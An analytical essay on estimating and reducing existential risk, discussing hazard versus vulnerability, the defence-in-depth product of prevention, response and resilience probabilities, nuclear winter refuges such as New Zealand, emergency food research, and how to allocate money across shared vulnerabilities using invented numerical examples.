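Writers who take a systemic view of existential risk often suggest that researchers have neglected vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues write that much of the literature implicitly conflates hazard and risk, and that this typically shows in any list of "existential risks". Cremer and Kemp call it simplistic to add up the predicted impacts of several hazards and ask whether the total would kill everyone. These are fair criticisms of how people write and reason, but they don't show that any particular estimate of P(X|H) omits vulnerability, since every such estimate contains some assumption about it.

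Futerman comes closest to showing an omission. He says that Ord judged climate change by asking whether heat stress could make the world uninhabitable, and that the philosopher William MacAskill asked whether global agriculture would collapse entirely. If Ord's 0.1% rested on heat stress alone, it would leave out cases where a society failed for other reasons while most of the planet remained habitable. But Ord's reply shows that he had considered other effects and kept them separate from the 0.1%. He also writes in *The Precipice* that his estimates assume people will make substantial efforts to reduce the dangers as they grow, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual.

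Halstead's report doesn't fit the charge of omission very well either, since it traces the effects of warming through conflict and migration. The dispute is about whether he followed the right pathways far enough. Manheim, who agrees with much of the talk, says people who work on reducing existential risk already know how complicated the subject is. He thinks the crude view is more common among readers who skim *The Precipice* and skip its footnotes and cautions.

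So the critics show only that published estimates leave vulnerability implicit, but an implicit assumption can still be mistaken. For example, a forecaster who estimates the probability of catastrophe given nuclear war may picture a war in today's climate, even though the estimate is meant to cover a century in which the climate will change.

To check whether an estimate includes the effect of warming on vulnerability, somebody could ask the forecaster for the probability of nuclear war in a moderately warm world and in a severely warm one, and for the probability of catastrophe given a war in each. Suppose the answers match the invented example, with a 10% chance of severe warming. War is more likely in the severely warm world, so about 18% of wars would happen there, and the overall probability of catastrophe given war should be 0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 3%, or about 1.4%. If the forecaster had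 published 1%, that would be good evidence that the estimate left out the effect. Futerman, Cremer and Kemp don't report a test like this, and neither do Arnscheidt and colleagues.

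## Comparing ways to reduce risk when the factors change

If a forecaster has estimated the chance of a hazard separately from the chance of catastrophe given that hazard, other people can ask which would take fewer resources to reduce. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to compare them. Harmful events happen constantly but almost none could kill everybody, which the paper attributes to three layers of defence. People avoid or discourage most harmful activities (prevention). When something harmful starts anyway, they try to stop it before it becomes a global catastrophe (response). If that fails, some people may still survive and rebuild (resilience).

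### Halving one probability

Extinction happens only if all three layers fail, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that a particular danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. If we call the initial catastrophe the hazard, the probability of extinction given the hazard is g × e.

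Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic has a 20% chance of starting (c), a 10% chance of then becoming a global catastrophe (g), and a 1% chance of then killing everyone (e). The probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one of the three reduces it to 1 in 10,000, which means taking 10 percentage points off c, 5 off g, or half a point off e. Equal reductions in percentage points therefore have unequal effects. Taking 5 points off g halves the risk, while taking 5 points off c reduces it by a quarter.

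Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people can halve the most times with the money available. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor choice. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g might be 98%. Halving it would mean raising the chance of containing the damage from 2% to 51%. It makes more sense to look for ways to deflect the asteroid, which lowers c, or to secure food production, which lowers e. But a small probability isn't always easy to halve either, so the choice depends on what each measure would cost and whether it would work.

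Costs also tend to rise as people use up the easy improvements. Suppose the first halving of any of the three probabilities costs $1 billion, and each further halving of the same probability costs twice as much as the one before. Spending $7 billion on prevention alone would halve c three times and cut the risk to 1/8 of its original level. Spreading the same money over all three layers would pay for five halvings and cut the risk to 1/32. A budget of $1 billion would pay for only one halving, so it couldn't be spread this way. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour investing in all three layers when the budget is large.

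Their stages follow the order of events, whereas hazard, exposure and vulnerability describe what produces the harm. One factor can therefore affect several stages. A long incubation period is a property of the pathogen, and so of the hazard, but it raises g because the disease spreads before anyone notices, and e because travellers can carry it to remote places. Measures against a pandemic show the same overlap:

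| Measure | Factor it changes | Probability it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Safer laboratories | Hazard | c |
| Closing borders early | Exposure | g, and e if some places stay uninfected |
| A treatment that most hospitals can give | Vulnerability | g and e |
| Food stores in remote communities | Vulnerability | e |

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines "response" as emergency services and public assistance during a disaster and immediately after it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also include work done years earlier if it helps keep a catastrophe from becoming global.

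The stages are useful because two events with the same name can call for different remedies. In one of their examples, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and everyone dies in the nuclear winter. In another, a conventional war escalates to nuclear war, and the survivors never regain advanced technology and die out much later in a disaster that such technology could easily have averted. A list of hazards would have one row for both. But reliable warning systems and emergency food would help most in the first case, while diplomacy and preserving technical knowledge would matter more in the second.

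The product doesn't cover every existential catastrophe. One could redefine e to include a collapse from which survivors never recover, but the product would still leave out an inescapable dystopia that might arise without a prior global catastrophe.

### Three hazards and a shared vulnerability

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare ways of reducing one danger but leave open how to divide money among several. Dividing it is harder when the dangers share a vulnerability. In an invented example, hazards A, B and C contribute 5, 3 and 2 in 10,000 to existential risk this century, without double counting. All three would do most of their harm by ruining harvests. A food programme would reduce the probability of catastrophe given each hazard by 20%, while a treaty would make hazard A 30% less likely.

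| Contribution, in 10,000 | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Food programme | 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Treaty | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 8.5 |
| Both | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The food programme lowers the risk by 2 in 10,000 and the treaty lowers it by 1.5 in 10,000, even though the treaty deals with the largest hazard and makes a larger percentage cut. Doing both lowers the risk by 3.2 in 10,000 rather than 3.5, because the treaty would prevent some of the events that the food programme would have made less deadly.

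The ranking depends on several assumptions. The treaty would be the better choice if any one of these were true:

- Hazard A would end humanity's prospects whatever people had to eat. The food programme would then help only against B and C, and would remove 1 in 10,000.
- The treaty would make A more than 40% less likely.
- The treaty would cost less than three quarters as much as the food programme, and people could use the savings equally well elsewhere.
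- A sometimes causes B. If the treaty also made B 20% less likely, it would remove 2.1 in 10,000.
- A later government would abandon the food programme after fifty years. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the programme would remove only 1 in 10,000.

The 20% figure also needs separate support. Feeding 20% more people would not necessarily reduce the probability of existential catastrophe by 20%, because existential catastrophe depends on crossing a threshold, not on the number of deaths alone.

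### Conditional probabilities that go out of date

To predict a treaty's effect, an analyst might lower P(H) and leave P(X|H) unchanged. This works only if the treaty prevents mild and severe events in equal proportion and doesn't alter the condition of the world.

The earlier example of moderate and severe events shows how large the error can be. Severe events were only a tenth of the total but accounted for 98% of the risk. Suppose a treaty prevents half of the moderate events and none of the severe ones. P(H) falls from 1% to 0.55%, so an analyst who kept P(X|H) at 0.00509 would report that existential risk had fallen by 45%. It would have fallen by less than 1%, because P(X|H) would have risen to about 0.0092, although no event had become more dangerous.

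Old figures also become misleading when vulnerability falls. If a hazard has a 5% chance of occurring and P(X|H) is 2%, the risk is 0.001. After a food programme halves P(X|H) to 1%, a diplomatic effort that halves the chance of the hazard reduces the risk by 0.00025. An analyst who still used 2% would estimate a reduction of 0.0005, which is twice the correct figure.

The world also changes without anyone intending it. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of occurring in each decade. If P(X|H) stayed at 1%, the risk over a century would be about 0.1%. If P(X|H) were 1% for the first fifty years and 4% for the next fifty, the risk would be about 0.25%. A forecast for a century therefore needs to estimate vulnerability over the whole century, not just today.

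New Zealand is an example of such a change. In the 1980s, researchers studied how a nuclear war would affect the country. Nick Wilson, who has since studied the question with Matt Boyd, finds their conclusions consistent with his own. But he told the University of Otago (2023) that New Zealand had become less resilient since the 1980s because it depended more on imported diesel and digital infrastructure. An estimate of P(X|H) from 1987 could therefore have been accurate then but be too low now.

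In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on which places would cope best with global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) note similar changes elsewhere: democracy is in decline, inequality is rising for most of the world's population, and supply chains are becoming more concentrated. They argue that all three reduce resilience to several hazards at once. These trends make it unlikely that P(X|H) has stayed the same, though they don't establish that it is rising overall, since medicine and food technology may be improving at the same time.

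### Refuges and islands

Islands far from the likely targets of a nuclear war are an obvious choice for reducing exposure, and the surrounding ocean would keep them warmer than the continents.

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, tested how much this would help. They reduced estimates of each country's food energy production by the losses that crop models predict after a nuclear war. They then looked for islands that would still produce at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough for people to avoid losing weight. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, only five of 38 island nations met this threshold: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. In preliminary figures, which changed slightly during peer review, Australia would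 still produce about 9,500 kilocalories per person per day and New Zealand about 4,000.

Growing enough food doesn't guarantee that people can harvest and deliver it. Boyd and Wilson also compared the islands on 13 indicators, such as energy supply, manufacturing and social cohesion, and examined New Zealand in detail. New Zealand ranked second, behind Australia. Yet it imports all its refined fuel, can't make many of the replacement parts for its farm and food-processing machinery, and relies on foreign experts for some essential repairs. Some of its major banks also keep operational data abroad. Boyd and Wilson think that if trade stopped, the country might fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming.

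They offer this as a reply to Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology and institutions. They show how it might lose them but don't estimate how likely this is, and the outcome depends heavily on how much trade would stop. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, another study of New Zealand, assumes a complete end to trade, even with Australia, and describes this as the worst case. A return to eighteenth-century farming would be an existential catastrophe only if it happened everywhere and nobody ever recovered. So the case study is a good reason to doubt a very low P(X|H) for nuclear war, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

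Distance protects New Zealand from the explosions but doesn't make it less vulnerable to a loss of imports. Local fuel production would.

Distance seems to have helped islands in the Covid-19 pandemic. Jehn and colleagues report 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored lower on health security. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not in other places, perhaps because few countries with land borders could seal them. These are correlations, and Covid-19 was far milder than a disease that could end humanity's prospects. A pathogen with a long incubation period might reach every island before any government closed its borders.

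The value of a purpose-built refuge depends partly on who would survive without it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that new shelters would add little, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection. The earlier example, in which a refuge for 10,000 people cut the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, assumed that nobody outside it would survive the pandemic. If other isolated groups would survive nine out of ten such pandemics, the probability would start at 0.1%, and the refuge would cut it to 0.05%. The refuge would still halve the risk, but the reduction would be 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.5. A refuge might also do little against an enemy who wanted to kill everyone and knew where it was.

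### Emergency food

Food that people can produce without normal harvests reduces vulnerability instead of exposure. It could help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, much as the food programme did in the invented example.

In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot, both with and without international food trade. They used linear optimisation, a method that searches for the best possible result within given limits. Such a model can show whether the world could feed itself if people made good use of what they had, but not whether governments would do so in the months after a war.

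Farmers could also change which crops they grow in each place. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, estimate that this would roughly double global food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. That might save billions of lives, but production could remain far below normal. Boyd and Wilson cite a model in which global food production falls by about 80% with 150 million tonnes of soot. If relocation doubled the remaining 20%, production would reach only 40% of normal. People could also eat crops that now go to livestock, but they would probably still need other foods.

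Until recently, nobody had tested such estimates on plants grown under simulated nuclear winter conditions. *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on wheat, canola and potatoes in growth chambers. All three crops gave viable yields in the conditions the researchers expect in the tropics. In temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, a failure that the crop models behind current food assessments don't include. The models may therefore overestimate wheat yields in cooler countries, although one experiment can't show how often stems would collapse in real fields or whether other varieties would stand up better.

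Some foods can be produced without farmland. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers whether the United States could feed itself if nobody could grow new plants outdoors or raise new livestock. Industrial foods could apparently do it, given some advance warning. One candidate is single-cell protein, which consists of microbes grown in tanks, but with current technology it doesn't provide complete nutrition. Factories would also have to produce other foods or supplements, which is possible but challenging according to the report. The United States is an intentionally favourable case. A country with fewer resources would probably find it harder, so success there would be weak evidence that the rest of the world could feed itself.

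P(X|H) depends partly on how much warning there is. A plan that works with a year's notice may fail after a sudden war, so an analyst would need a separate estimate for each case. Governments could reduce the difference between the estimates by storing enough food to last until the factories were ready.

Emergency foods also differ in which hazards they help against. Factories that turn gas into protein could be valuable when the sky is dark but useless when a solar storm has shut down the electricity grid. Farms that use little fertiliser would cope well without industry, as Jehn and colleagues note, but their lower yields would leave less food to spare in a nuclear winter. Dependence on harvests makes people vulnerable to many hazards, but no single food programme would reduce that vulnerability equally for all of them.

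### When changing one factor changes another

A measure that lowers one probability can raise another. Protection might encourage riskier conduct. For example, leaders who believed their country could survive a nuclear winter might become more willing to risk a war. In the invented example, a 20% reduction in P(X|H) would not lower the overall risk if it made all three hazards 25% more likely, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An increase of just over 6% would be enough to make the treaty the better choice. The hazards would have to become twice as likely to cancel a measure that halved P(X|H).

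Emergency food seems unlikely to have an effect that large. Even with food stores, a leader who starts a nuclear war can expect to lose cities, allies and perhaps their own life. The worry is stronger for measures that protect only the people taking the risk, such as private bunkers for the owners of a dangerous laboratory.

Joining an alliance could also reduce P(H) while increasing exposure. A country protected by another state's nuclear weapons may be less likely to be attacked, but Jehn and colleagues point out that membership makes it a more likely target if war comes.

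A remedy can also create a new vulnerability. A world that depends on sprayed particles to reflect sunlight, for example, would warm rapidly if the spraying suddenly stopped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a spraying programme reduces the existential risk from warming from 0.001 to 0.0004 per century. The programme has a 10% chance of being interrupted, and an interruption has a 0.2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This adds 0.0002, so the total risk is 0.0006 and the programme is still worthwhile. It would do more harm than good if an interruption had more than a 0.6% chance of causing catastrophe.

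The estimate for an interruption should account for the other disaster that would probably have caused it. An interruption would be less likely if several countries were able to take over the spraying.

Other side effects are smaller and can either raise or lower risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the spread of the disease but may also slow research on a treatment. Successful prevention can also leave people out of practice at responding. Jehn and colleagues report that previous experience of epidemics seems to protect countries in later ones, so a country that had prevented every small outbreak might handle a large one badly. Holding exercises would be a better way to stay in practice than allowing outbreaks.

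### The case for organising work by hazard

Governments have good practical reasons to keep organising their work by hazard, even if reducing a shared vulnerability can lower risk more than reducing the largest hazard. Astronomers know how to find asteroids and epidemiologists know how to trace an outbreak, but neither could easily do the other's job. Government departments are divided along similar lines. A health ministry has staff and legal powers to deal with infectious disease, but no authority over missiles. It is also easier to check whether an asteroid survey has found the asteroids it was meant to find than whether society has become less fragile.

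Prevention in particular depends on the hazard. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that natural and engineered pandemics might need different policies even if they spread in the same way and damaged the same systems. For example, safer laboratories would not prevent a virus from jumping from bats to farmers.

Even research on general resilience relies on specialists. Jehn and colleagues searched a database for studies of resilience to global catastrophes, but the search missed much of the relevant work, including research on volcanoes. To fill the gaps, they invited experts on volcanoes, cyberattacks, nuclear winter and societal collapse, who added 77 of the 152 documents in the review.

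The weakness of this arrangement is that nobody may be responsible for what the hazards have in common. If each hazard in the invented example had its own department, the department for A would choose a treaty that reduces the risk from A by 1.5 in 10,000 over a food programme that reduces it by 1 in 10,000. The food programme would reduce the risks from B and C by only 0.6 and 0.4 in 10,000, so their departments might not fund it either, even though it would reduce the total risk by 2 in 10,000, more than the treaty would.

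New Zealand may have had this problem. In 2023 Boyd told the University of Otago that he and Wilson knew of no New Zealand plan for a catastrophe that blocked out sunlight, and no decision about who would get rationed supplies first. He wanted the government to include such catastrophes in its national risk assessment. Boyd and Wilson have also suggested a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. A commissioner with a budget could pay for a food programme that no single department would fund, while astronomers, doctors and diplomats kept working on the hazards they understand.
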